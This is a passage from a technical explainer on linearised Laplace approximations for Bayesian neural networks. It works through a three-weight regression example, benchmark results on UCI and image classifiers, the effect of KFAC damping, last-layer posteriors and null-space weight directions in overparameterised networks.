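Suppose the function has to rise somewhere between two clusters of data, but the data don't determine where. Moving the rise to the left while still fitting both clusters requires changing several weights together. An approximate posterior that treats the weights as independent can't represent these coordinated changes. Any spread in a single weight spoils the fit at the data, so variational inference shrinks the spread, which removes the uncertainty in the gap. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the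 diagonal of the GGN has the same problem.

### Uncertainty over functions instead of weights

The widening is easier to understand in terms of function values. The linearised network is linear in the weights, and the prior over weights is Gaussian, so its outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This makes it a Gaussian process. With prior covariance $S_0 = \delta^{-1}I$, the covariance function is

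$$k(x,x') = J(x)\,S_0\,J(x')^{\top}.$$

Two inputs have a high covariance if the same weight changes move both outputs in the same direction. Write $X$ for the $N$ training inputs and $K$ for the matrix of their covariances with one another. For a network with one output, observing the data reduces the variance at $x$ to

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big(K + \sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}k(X,x).$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the part that the training data remove. The Woodbury matrix identity shows that $v(x)$ equals $J(x)\Sigma J(x)^{\top}$, the variance in the weight-space formula. Computing $v(x)$ from these two terms requires inverting an $N \times N$ matrix instead of the $P \times P$ matrix in the weight-space formula. As Immer noted, this makes the full posterior covariance feasible to compute for a huge network with few data. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical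 Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) avoids both inversions by training a set of linearised networks whose spread approximates the same Gaussian process.

Khan and colleagues rewrote their linear regression on altered targets as this Gaussian process and tried it on a standard one-dimensional dataset after deleting the points between $x = 1.5$ and $x = 3$. In the gap, the linearised error bars were wider than those from sampling the network and those of a standard Gaussian process. The evidence is only a plot, though, and wider error bars are not always better. The sampled version also used a diagonal Gaussian, so missing correlations may explain part of the difference.

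With $\delta = 1$, the covariance function is the neural tangent kernel, $J(x)J(x')^{\top}$. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to describe how a gradient step on one example changes the prediction for another. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, it stays constant during training, so theorists usually compute it at the random starting weights. Linearised Laplace instead computes it at the trained weights of a finite network, which can greatly change the uncertainty. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) tests both choices on a particle-physics problem, reconstructing a parton distribution function, which describes how a proton's momentum is divided among its constituents. The uncertainty was faithful or slightly too large with the trained network's kernel, but far too small with the kernel at random initialisation, where the reconstruction also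 missed the height of the peak. Training evidently changes which inputs are similar under the kernel, and the error bars depend on that similarity.

### An example with two training points

Consider a small ReLU network with fixed input weights and three uncertain weights:

$$f(x) = w_1\max(0,x) + w_2\max(0,-x) + b.$$

It draws two straight lines that meet at $x = 0$, where their height is $b$. The Jacobian is $J(x) = (\max(0,x),\ \max(0,-x),\ 1)$. Let each weight have prior variance 1, let the noise variance be 0.01, and put the training inputs at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, where the Jacobians are $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,0,1)$. Each training output then has prior variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The output at $x = 0$ has prior variance 1 and covariance 1 with each training output, so

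$$v(0) = 1 - \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.01 & 1\\ 1 & 2.01\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - \frac{2}{3.01} = 0.34.$$

The table compares the resulting standard deviations with those of the best mean-field approximation. Keeping only the diagonal of the GGN gives the same figures as mean-field here. None of these numbers require the targets.

| Input | Before seeing data | Full covariance | Independent weights |
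|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$, in the gap | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| $x = \pm 1$, at the data | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| $x = \pm 3$, beyond the data | 3.16 | 1.18 | 0.31 |

The full covariance gives an error bar nearly six times as wide in the gap as at the data, while independent weights give one that is narrower in the gap. The difference comes from a single direction in weight space. Raising $b$ by 1 and lowering both slopes by 1 leaves both training predictions unchanged, but raises the prediction at $x = 0$ by 1 and lowers the predictions at $x = \pm 3$ by 2. The data contain no information about this change, so the posterior keeps all the prior uncertainty about it.

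For neural networks, *AdaptNTK* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) shows that as the noise goes to zero, the variance becomes the squared distance between the test Jacobian and the space spanned by the training Jacobians, up to the factor $1/\delta$. Near a training point, the Jacobian of a smooth network is close to that point's Jacobian, so the distance is small. In a gap or beyond the data, the Jacobian usually has a component outside that space, so the distance is larger.

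Foong and colleagues found that the linearised error bars jumped from one input to the next when they replaced smooth tanh units with ReLUs. The Jacobian with respect to the input weights changes suddenly wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and the variance changes with it. They therefore used only tanh networks for Laplace in their UCI tests.

The distance is also measured between Jacobians, not inputs, so an unusual input can have a Jacobian close to those of the training data. *CLAPS* (2025), which uses a Laplace approximation of the last layer only, lists as a limitation that the earlier layers may map a badly shifted input to familiar features, in which case the error bar hardly widens. The size of the test Jacobian is not enough by itself either. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses only this size, which amounts to keeping the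 prior variance and ignoring the training data. In its experiment on a nonlinear regression problem, the full Laplace variance was substantially better.

### Choosing what to measure next

The targets affect $v(x)$ only through the trained weights. If those stay fixed, one can calculate how much a new measurement at $x'$ would reduce the uncertainty at $x$ before making it:

$$v_{\text{new}}(x) = v(x) - \frac{c(x,x')^2}{\sigma^2 + v(x')},$$

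where $c(x,x')$ is the current posterior covariance between the two outputs. Antorán Cabiscol uses linearised error bars in this way to choose the angles for computed tomography scans, and gets better images with a lower radiation dose.

Ananth and Yue test the idea on neural networks that predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. The training labels come from quantum-chemical calculations that take a lot of computation, so it helps to choose carefully which molecular configurations to label. The linearised variance, compressed by a random projection to save computation, tended to be high where the force errors were large. The rank correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.35 for dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. On a dataset of chemical reactions, their method, which uses this variance to choose training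 data, reached a given force error with about 450 labelled configurations, compared with nearly 1,000 for the ensemble.

Much of that benefit came from updating the variance after each choice. Without the updates, a batch of 50 can contain many near-duplicates, and the final error was about 3 instead of 1.2 kcal/mol per ångström. The result supports the claims that linearised error bars rank errors well and can be updated with little compute. But ranking errors is easier than getting the widths right, because doubling every error bar leaves the ranking unchanged.

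### Beyond the last data point

The update formula also shows how error bars can become too narrow. In the example with two training points, a third measurement at $x = 0$ would shrink the standard deviation at $x = 3$ from 1.18 to 0.36, even though there is no data beyond $x = 1$. This happens because three measurements are enough to determine the model's three weights, and the model is a straight line to the right of zero. The new error bar is justified only if the real function is a straight line there too. Linearised error bars cover uncertainty about the weights of the tangent model, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong shape.

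Far from the data, the shape of the error bars depends largely on the activation function. In a tanh network the hidden units saturate, so the prediction, its Jacobian and the width of the error bars all approach constant values. In a ReLU network all three grow linearly. If the true function grows faster than linearly, its distance from the prediction eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard deviations. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* includes a small test of this kind, with 20 noisy points from $y = x^3$ between −4 and 4 and test points between −5 and 5. The Laplace approximation of a neural network was well calibrated where there were data but fitted poorly outside that range.

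Forgione and Piga (2023), in *Neural State-Space Models*, tested linearised intervals for a dynamics model, a network that predicts how a system's state changes over time. They trained the network on a simulated electronic circuit, using input signals with frequencies up to 2 kHz, and computed intervals that should contain the true output 99.7% of the time. On new signals of the same kind, the intervals contained it 99.2% of the time. Coverage fell to 96.1% when they doubled the signal's amplitude, and to 80.6% when they used frequencies up to 10 kHz.

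The error bars did widen in the last two tests. The weight uncertainty, as a percentage of the predicted output, rose from 0.33% on familiar signals to 2.1% for the larger amplitude and 4.0% for the higher frequencies. This works well as a warning that the model is outside its range, and it requires no measurement of the real output, but it greatly understates how large the error might be. The circuit responds in a particular way near 5.5 kHz that never appears in the training signals, and the weight uncertainty accounts for this poorly.

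Within the range of the data, the error bars can instead be too wide. In a UCI regression test, *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) found that linearised Laplace intervals with a nominal coverage of 85% covered 92.1% of the test points, and 95% intervals covered 96.7%. Newer methods also compete strongly on ordinary test sets. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), which puts the uncertainty on a network's activations instead of its weights, reports a better NLL than several variants of linearised Laplace on three large regression datasets.

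### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation seeks the maximum or minimum of a function that takes substantial time or resources to evaluate, such as the result of a physical experiment. It fits a surrogate model to the evaluations so far. An acquisition function then uses the surrogate's mean and uncertainty to choose the next input, balancing inputs with promising predictions against inputs about which little is known. Two common acquisition functions are expected improvement, the average amount by which a new value would beat the best so far, and the upper confidence bound, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Gaussian processes with standard covariance functions are still by far the most common surrogates, according to *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models* (Doumont, Moss and Hennig, 2026).

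Linearised Laplace is an obvious candidate for Bayesian optimisation, since it is a Gaussian process with a neural network as its mean. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) tested it on three minimisation problems. Two were standard test functions of two variables, Branin and Ackley. In the third, the input was a 784-pixel image and the value to minimise was its distance from a particular handwritten digit. Every run started from 20 random inputs and used expected improvement. The baselines were random search and a Gaussian process with the usual RBF covariance, which depends only on the distance between inputs.

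Linearised Laplace matched or beat the Gaussian process on all three problems. The gap was largest on the image problem, where the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search while linearised Laplace got close to the target within a few iterations. Results varied less from run to run with a convolutional network, which is designed for images, than with an ordinary one. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the success to the accuracy of the networks' predictions. That seems right, but it means the experiment is a weak test of the error bars. There was no baseline search that followed only the plain network's predictions, which would have helped to separate the effect of the predictions from that of the error bars.

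In a broader benchmark, *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) found, however, that linearised Laplace did poorly on the group of synthetic single-objective problems that included Branin. No surrogate was best on every problem, but standard Gaussian processes performed well. Kristiadi and colleagues also report a poor result for Laplace, on a set of small classification problems that score predictions for several inputs jointly. The plain network scored 0.39 and the two Laplace versions 0.57 and 0.64, where lower is better and uniform guessing scores 1. Their accuracy was nearly the same. Kristiadi and colleagues had expected Laplace to do at least as well as the plain network and could not explain why it didn't.

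The pitfall in their title concerns searches without limits on the input. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces. Along any straight line leading away from the data, the input eventually crosses the last boundary between pieces, and from there on the output is linear in the distance $t$. The Jacobian is linear in $t$ too, so the standard deviation also grows roughly in proportion to $t$. If the mean has slope $m$ and the standard deviation has slope $s$, the upper confidence bound far from the data is approximately

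$$\text{constant} + (m + \beta s)\,t,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on uncertainty. If $m + \beta s$ is positive in even one direction, the best next input is infinitely far away. In the example with two training points, $s$ is about 0.58. With $\beta = 2$ the search runs off to infinity unless the fitted lines fall by more than about 1.2 per unit on both sides. A Gaussian process with an RBF covariance doesn't have this problem, because far from the data its mean returns to the prior mean and its variance levels off at the prior variance.

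The same linear growth is useful in classification. The probit approximation divides the mean logit by roughly its standard deviation, a step that regression lacks. Because the two grow together, the confidence levels off below 100%.

All three successful searches had fixed bounds on the inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting such bounds and spreading the starting points at random inside them, which keeps most of the search in regions where the network has nearby data. They call this a "hotfix" that reduces the problem only to some degree. They also suggest using a different activation function, or an acquisition function that avoids the regions where the network has become linear. Avoiding those regions would make the search more local, giving up some exploration in return for predictions that the data support.

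## Image classifiers: one posterior, two kinds of prediction

In classification, unlike in regression, the linearised predictive can differ from the trained network in accuracy as well as in confidence. In the main benchmark for this case, Immer and colleagues built Gaussian posteriors around trained classifiers and compared sampled and linearised predictions from them with those of the plain network.

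### Eight small tasks

The first experiments used eight tabular datasets from the UCI repository, with two to ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 tanh units, small enough for a full covariance matrix. Immer and colleagues split each dataset ten times into 70% training, 15% validation and 15% test data. They trained a separate network for each of ten prior precisions and, for each method, chose the network with the best validation score. The table gives the NLL on test data, with the smallest dataset first.

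| Dataset | Examples | Trained network | Sampled | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.86 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Cancer | 569 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Australian | 690 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Vehicle | 846 | 0.420 | 0.885 | 0.428 |
| Waveform | 1,000 | 0.335 | 0.516 | 0.339 |
| Digits | 1,797 | 0.094 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 0.230 | 0.482 | 0.241 |

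The linearised predictive beat the sampled one on all eight datasets. It beat the trained network on the three smallest datasets and lost to it on the other five, usually by about 0.01 or less. The gains on glass and ionosphere were larger than the standard errors. A network trained on 150 examples is likely to be overconfident, which may explain why the small datasets benefited most, but eight datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

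On Digits, the linearised predictive was less accurate and less well calibrated than the trained network. The trained network was right on 97.4% of the test examples with an ECE of 0.016, so it had little overconfidence to remove. The linearised predictive was right on 96.4% with an ECE of 0.141, so its average confidence was only about 82%. This is underfitting, though much milder than with sampling, where average confidence was about 45%.

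The design of the experiment probably contributed to this result. The prior precision $\delta$ set both the weight decay during training and the width of the posterior afterwards, so a narrower posterior required a more heavily regularised network. Raising $\delta$ only after training would shrink the Gaussian towards a single point and bring the linearised predictive closer to the trained network's own prediction. Tuning $\delta$ this way on validation data would make a result as poor as 0.250 against 0.094 very unlikely. Immer and colleagues used the same $\delta$ for both because the trained weights are no longer a MAP estimate if $\delta$ changes after training.

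They also refitted the linearised model with variational inference, which lowered the NLL on digits to 0.150. They call this the best method overall, but it clearly beat the trained network only on vehicle (0.402 against 0.420). The sampled predictive did better on all eight datasets with one hidden layer than with two, which again suggests that nonlinearity causes its poor performance.

### The image benchmarks

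The larger experiments use three standard sets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Full covariance matrices are far too large for these networks, so Immer and colleagues used KFAC. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 512 outputs, the exact block of the GGN has about 275 billion entries. KFAC approximates this block by replacing an average of products over the training examples with a product of averages. It then stores only a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix that summarises the layer's inputs and a 512 × 512 matrix that summarises the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, about 1.3 million entries in total.

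The table gives the main results, averaged over five random seeds. The FashionMNIST network has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the CIFAR-10 network has nine convolutional blocks. The out-of-distribution detection tests used MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images for the FashionMNIST network and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Out-of-distribution AUC |
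|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, trained network | 91.39% | 0.258 | 0.017 | 0.864 |
| FashionMNIST, sampled | 84.42% | 0.942 | 0.411 | 0.945 |
| FashionMNIST, sampled with damping | 91.20% | 0.265 | 0.024 | 0.947 |
| FashionMNIST, linearised | 92.25% | 0.244 | 0.012 | 0.955 |
| FashionMNIST, linearised (Gaussian process) | 91.36% | 0.250 | 0.007 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10, trained network | 80.92% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
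| CIFAR-10, sampled | 21.74% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-10, sampled with damping | 80.78% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10, linearised | 81.37% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10, linearised (Gaussian process) | 81.01% | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

### Against sampling, a very large gain

On CIFAR-10, the sampled predictive had an accuracy of 21.74%, compared with 10% for guessing. Its NLL was 2.114, close to the 2.303 from giving every class the same probability. Averaging over the weights had erased most of what the network had learned. The linearised predictive, with a KFAC posterior built in the same way, reached 81.37% accuracy.

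ECE barely reflects this failure (0.095 for sampling against 0.084 for linearisation) because the sampled predictive's low confidence roughly matched its low accuracy. On FashionMNIST, the sampled predictive was right 84% of the time but had an average confidence of about 43%, so its ECE was very high.

The collapse on CIFAR-10 is the extreme case. With another CIFAR-10 network, built like the FashionMNIST one, the sampled predictive reached 72.49% and the linearised one 77.44%. The network that collapsed took so much computation to train that Immer and colleagues tried only six prior precisions instead of 16. A better prior precision might have helped sampling a little, but on the UCI tasks the linearised predictive did better at every prior precision they plotted.

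Sampling did better at out-of-distribution detection. Its AUC on FashionMNIST was 0.945, well above the trained network's 0.864, although Immer and colleagues, who report these figures, write that it was consistently the worst method for detection. Detection requires only that predictions have higher entropy on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, which is possible even when they are far too uncertain about both.

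### Against the trained network, a small and mixed one

The linearised predictive's NLL on CIFAR-10 was 0.601 (standard error 0.008), compared with 0.605 (0.007) for the trained network, which is no real difference. Its ECE was worse, at 0.084 against 0.066. On FashionMNIST, the linearised predictive did better than the trained network on all four measures. Across the six combinations of dataset and network that Immer and colleagues tested, its NLL was never worse than the trained network's, but it was better by at most 0.014.

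Even these small differences are hard to interpret. The prior precision was chosen separately for each method, and a separate network was trained for each precision, so the two rows may describe different networks. This probably explains most of the accuracy gain on FashionMNIST (92.25% against 91.39%), because averaging over logits centred on an unchanged mean seldom changes which class is most probable.

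The gain in out-of-distribution detection was clearer. Averaging raised the AUC from 0.792 to 0.843 for one CIFAR-10 network, from 0.864 to 0.955 on FashionMNIST, and from 0.806 to 0.970 for a fully connected network on MNIST. The other CIFAR-10 network scored 0.809 with and without averaging.

There is a good reason to expect the benefit here. Merely softening all predictions by the same factor does little for detection. With two classes, dividing every logit by the same number leaves the order of the entropies exactly as it was. A large rise in AUC needs logit variances that differ between inputs, and the linearised variance does differ, because it depends on how a test image's Jacobian compares with those of the training images. (A different choice of network could also contribute.)

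The rows marked "Gaussian process" give a cleaner comparison. They use the function-space form of the linearised model, which needs covariances between training examples instead of between weights. This would again be infeasible with all the training images, so Immer and colleagues kept only 3,200 of them. Each training point can only reduce the variance, so dropping data leaves too much of it. To compensate, they multiplied the prior precision by roughly $N/M$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $M$ is the number kept, and tuned the exact factor on validation data. They applied the method to the network with the best validation score without any averaging, so the trained network and the Gaussian process share the same weights.

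In this comparison, the gain over the trained network on CIFAR-10 is substantial, with NLL falling from 0.605 to 0.555, ECE falling from 0.066 to 0.017, and the AUC rising from 0.792 to 0.820. Immer and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the full covariance, which the Gaussian process uses implicitly and the weight-space version only approximates with KFAC. The extra scale factor is an equally plausible explanation, because it let them adjust the width of the posterior without retraining the network, which they could not do with the KFAC version. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also lacks a comparison with temperature scaling, a much simpler remedy for overconfidence that divides all logits by one number tuned on validation data.

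### Why damping makes sampling work

Ritter and colleagues had reported good results in 2018 with KFAC and sampling, on the face of it a contradiction. Immer and colleagues traced the difference to a step called damping. Write $Q$ and $W$ for the two KFAC matrices of a layer. The inverse covariance should be $Q \otimes W + \delta I$, where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product. This sum is generally not a Kronecker product itself, which makes it awkward to invert and sample from. Ritter and colleagues therefore divided the prior between the two factors:

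$$(Q+\sqrt{\delta}\,I)\otimes(W+\sqrt{\delta}\,I) = Q\otimes W + \delta I + \sqrt{\delta}\,\big(Q\otimes I + I\otimes W\big).$$

The last term should not be there. It has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only increase the inverse covariance and make the posterior narrower.

The eigenvalues show where the narrowing happens. If $q$ is an eigenvalue of $Q$ and $w$ one of $W$, the variance in the corresponding weight direction changes from

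$$\frac{1}{qw+\delta} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{qw+\delta+\sqrt{\delta}\,(q+w)}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, damping shrinks the standard deviation by only 1% when $q$ and $w$ are both 100, but from 1 to 0.10 when $q$ is 100 and $w$ is 0. It therefore hardly affects directions that the data determine, but removes most of the variance in many directions that the data leave undetermined. Sampled weights then stay closer to the trained weights, where the network behaves much like its linear approximation.

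Damping is unnecessary as a computational shortcut, because Immer and colleagues showed that the eigendecompositions of $Q$ and $W$ give the exact inverse of $Q \otimes W + \delta I$ with essentially the same amount of computation. The benefit of damping came from the unintended change it made to the posterior.

On both CIFAR-10 networks, sampling with damping had a better NLL and ECE than the linearised predictive without damping. But on fully connected networks it was less accurate than the trained network, reaching 93.14% against 98.22% on MNIST and 83.34% against 88.09% on FashionMNIST. When Immer and colleagues kept the damped posterior and switched to linearised predictions, accuracy rose to 98.39% on MNIST and 88.77% on FashionMNIST.

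Damping also made linearised predictions worse at detecting out-of-distribution images. Their AUC on this task fell from 0.955 to 0.905 for the convolutional network on FashionMNIST, and from 0.970 to 0.921 for the fully connected one on MNIST. Evidently, some of the variance that damping removes had helped to identify unfamiliar images.

### Diagonal and KFAC covariances

Immer and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a diagonal covariance. The table gives the NLL for all six combinations, without damping.

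| Dataset and network | Trained network | Sampled, diagonal | Sampled, KFAC | Linearised, diagonal | Linearised, KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.061 | 0.369 | 0.576 | 0.189 | 0.054 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.017 | 0.947 | 1.176 | 0.160 | 0.017 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 0.347 | 0.602 | 0.842 | 0.418 | 0.340 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 0.258 | 0.809 | 0.942 | 0.397 | 0.244 |
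| CIFAR-10, mixed layers | 0.680 | 1.333 | 1.274 | 0.783 | 0.679 |
| CIFAR-10, all convolutional | 0.605 | 2.110 | 2.114 | 0.968 | 0.601 |

With a diagonal covariance, the linearised predictive was worse than the trained network every time. On the last network it kept 80.26% accuracy, but its average confidence dropped to about 45%. Linearisation alone therefore does not prevent underfitting, which is consistent with the much looser variance bound for diagonal covariances.

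For sampling, the order is mostly reversed. The cruder covariance had the lower NLL in five of the six cases, although the difference is negligible in one of them. A likely reason is that keeping correlations makes the Gaussian wider. If $A$ is the inverse covariance, the variance of weight $i$ is $(A^{-1})_{ii}$, which is never smaller than the diagonal approximation $1/A_{ii}$. This extra width does little harm in the linearised model, because correlated changes to several weights cancel out in the predictions. In the original network they cancel only while the changes are small, so the wider Gaussian can make sampled predictions worse.

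### Treating only some of the weights as uncertain

Much of current practice goes back to *Laplace Redux* (2021), in which Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues released a software library for Laplace approximations and compared its options on image classifiers. They found diagonal covariances significantly worse than KFAC and advised against them. They also found that, for an already trained network, a posterior over only the last layer usually did better than one over all the weights, because it underfitted less. Their recommended default was a last-layer KFAC posterior, with the prior precision chosen by marginal likelihood after training.

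Later papers sometimes misreport these findings. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* correctly cites the comparison as evidence that last-layer variants often match or beat more faithful ones, but wrongly says the same of diagonal variants. It concludes from both that the structure of the covariance matters little.

With a last-layer posterior, sampling and linearising are equivalent, and the method takes little more computation than the plain network. But it seems to lose the main advantage Immer and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10, Daxberger and colleagues' default last-layer method lowered average confidence on unfamiliar images from 76.1% to 69.0%, but raised the out-of-distribution AUC only from 0.921 to 0.922. An ensemble of networks reached 0.940. Another last-layer variant cut confidence to 55.7% and still had an AUC of only 0.924. Lower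 confidence on unfamiliar images is useful, but it doesn't help distinguish them from familiar ones if confidence on the familiar ones falls too. The two papers used different networks and test images, so the contrast with Immer and colleagues is only suggestive.

Daxberger and colleagues also tested the last-layer method on five datasets with realistic shifts, such as tumour images from hospitals absent from the training data. It was less overconfident and much better calibrated than the trained network. On the classification tasks, temperature scaling, which tunes only a single number, did about as well.

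A last-layer posterior is one example of a subnetwork Laplace approximation, which fixes most weights at their trained values and puts a Gaussian over the rest. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that every such method underestimates the variance of the full linearised predictive, and that the gap can only shrink as the subset grows. They prove this for an idealised average over inputs, but for a single output and a fixed prior precision there is a short argument at each input. If $j$ is the Jacobian there, then

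$$j\,\Sigma\,j^{\top} = \max_{u}\,\big(2\,ju - u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u\big).$$

Fixing some weights forces the corresponding entries of $u$ to be zero, so the maximum is taken over fewer choices and cannot increase. In the three-weight regression example with a gap between two training points, leaving only $b$ uncertain reduces the standard deviation in the gap from 0.58 to 0.07.

This result suggests that last-layer methods underfit less at least partly because they include less variance, and so stay closer to the trained network. This helps when the full posterior is too wide, as it seems to have been for the digits task, but hurts when the missing variance would have revealed an unfamiliar input. Raha and colleagues propose treating as uncertain only the subset of weights that most influence predictions, as measured by the average squared derivative of the output with respect to each weight.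 A smaller prior precision can make up for some of the missing variance, but it widens the posterior only for the weights in the subset.

### Low-rank covariances and current practice

Another way to save memory is to keep only a few weight directions, those with the highest curvature. If the method then gives all other directions zero variance, it discards the wrong ones, because the posterior is widest where the curvature is lowest. In a regression example from *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, with 1,000 training points and 50 directions, linearised intervals that should have contained 95% of held-out points contained about 40%. Sampling with 43 directions reached its target of 90%, but only by making the intervals much too wide in places and worsening the mean prediction.

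As a remedy, the paper divides the data's contribution to the posterior by the number of training examples. Sampling then reaches the target with two directions. This works for calibration, but the result is not the standard Bayesian posterior, because it no longer narrows with more data.

Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, instead restore the missing variance. They estimate the total variance the discarded directions should have and spread most of it evenly among them, with a separate correction for their correlation with the directions kept. On a FashionMNIST network with 11,878 weights, small enough to compute the exact covariance, the corrected version matched the NLL and ECE obtained with the exact covariance to within the standard errors.

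Posteriors over all the weights are feasible for moderately sized image classifiers. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses KFAC on every layer of a CIFAR-10 network. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) uses diagonal and Kronecker-factored covariances, but only for small matrices added to a larger model. Both papers linearise the predictions. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, last-layer versions remain the most practical.

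Because last-layer posteriors are popular, some recent comparisons are easy to misread. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) lists sampled and linearised Laplace as separate baselines, but computes both from a last-layer KFAC posterior in its CIFAR-scale experiments. With the same prior precision, the two methods give the same distribution over logits, so any difference in their scores must come from sampling noise or from how each method averages the softmax. Testing whether linearisation helps requires a posterior that includes earlier layers.

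## Overparameterised networks: weight changes that leave the training fit alone

When every layer's weights are uncertain, many changes to a large network's weights barely affect its training predictions. Roy and colleagues attribute the underfitting of sampled predictions to these changes. Their explanation is meant for overparameterised networks, which have more weights than the training set has outputs to fit. Unlike the consistency argument, it gives a reason for sampling to fail worse in some networks than in others, because it implies that the damage grows with the number of surplus weights.

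### Two parts of every sample

A training set of $N$ examples with $C$ outputs each gives the network $NC$ numbers to fit. Stacking the Jacobians of all the examples gives a matrix $J$ with $NC$ rows and $P$ columns. The GGN is $J^{\top}\Lambda J$, so at most $NC$ independent weight directions can have positive curvature, and its null space has dimension at least $P - NC$. Moving the weights within the null space leaves every training prediction unchanged to first order.

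Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of the GGN, $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues and $r$ the number of positive ones. Adding $\delta I$ raises every eigenvalue by $\delta$, and inverting gives

$$\Sigma = \sum_{\lambda_i > 0}\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\delta}\,u_iu_i^{\top} \;+\; \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{\lambda_i = 0}u_iu_i^{\top}.$$

Each sample from the Gaussian therefore splits into

$$\theta = \theta^* + v_{\text{fit}} + v_{\text{null}}, \qquad v_{\text{fit}} = \sum_{\lambda_i>0}\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\delta}}\,u_i, \qquad v_{\text{null}} = \sum_{\lambda_i=0}\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\sqrt{\delta}}\,u_i,$$

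where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. The data reduce the variance of $v_{\text{fit}}$. They leave $v_{\text{null}}$ with the full prior variance of $1/\delta$ in every direction.

In regression, $J(x_n)\,v_{\text{null}} = 0$ at every training input $x_n$, so the linearised network's output there is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x_n,\theta) = f(x_n,\theta^*) + J(x_n)\,v_{\text{fit}}.$$

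In the linearised model, the null-space part of a weight change does not affect the training predictions. In classification it may shift all the logits of an example by the same amount, but this leaves the probabilities unchanged. This need not hold in the original network. The weight settings that reproduce the training predictions usually form a curved surface, and the null space is the flat plane that touches it at $\theta^*$, so a long step along the plane leaves the surface and changes the training predictions.

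At a new input, $J(x)\,v_{\text{null}}$ is usually not zero, and much of the useful uncertainty comes from these null-space directions. In the earlier regression example with three weights and two training points, the single null-space direction contributes 0.333 of the 0.336 total variance in the gap. The linearised predictive therefore needs the null-space variance, even though the same variance can ruin a sampled prediction.

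### A network with two weights

Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the network $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$. Multiplying $w_2$ by a positive number and dividing $w_1$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For positive weights and a single training input at $x = 1$, the output is $w_1w_2$, so all the settings on the hyperbola $w_1w_2 = 1$ fit a target of 1 equally well.

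At the weights $(1, 1)$ the Jacobian is also $(1, 1)$, and the null space is the single direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. A step of length $s$ along it gives

$$f_{\text{lin}} = 1, \qquad f = \Big(1+\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\Big) = 1 - \tfrac{s^2}{2},$$

as long as $w_2$ stays positive. A unit step therefore leaves the linearised output at 1 and moves the real output to 0.5. With a prior precision of 1, a unit step is one standard deviation. Averaging the real output over this direction gives 0.56, while the linearised average is still 1.

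In this network, the spread that null-space weight changes add to the sampled predictions is entirely error. Every point on the hyperbola gives the same function, so moving along it should not create uncertainty at any input. The linearised model has no such spread, because its Jacobian is $(x, x)$ at positive $x$, which is perpendicular to the null direction, and zero at negative $x$.

### Why surplus weights make it worse

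The expected squared length of the null-space part is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_{\text{null}}\rVert^2 = \frac{P-r}{\delta}.$$

With $r$ and $\delta$ fixed, every surplus weight adds another $1/\delta$, and samples land further and further from the trained weights. Distance alone does not prove harm, since a wider network might also be closer to linear. A slightly larger example shows what can happen. Take $K$ hidden units without the ReLU, so that the algebra is exact:

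$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_ib_ix, \qquad a_i = b_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

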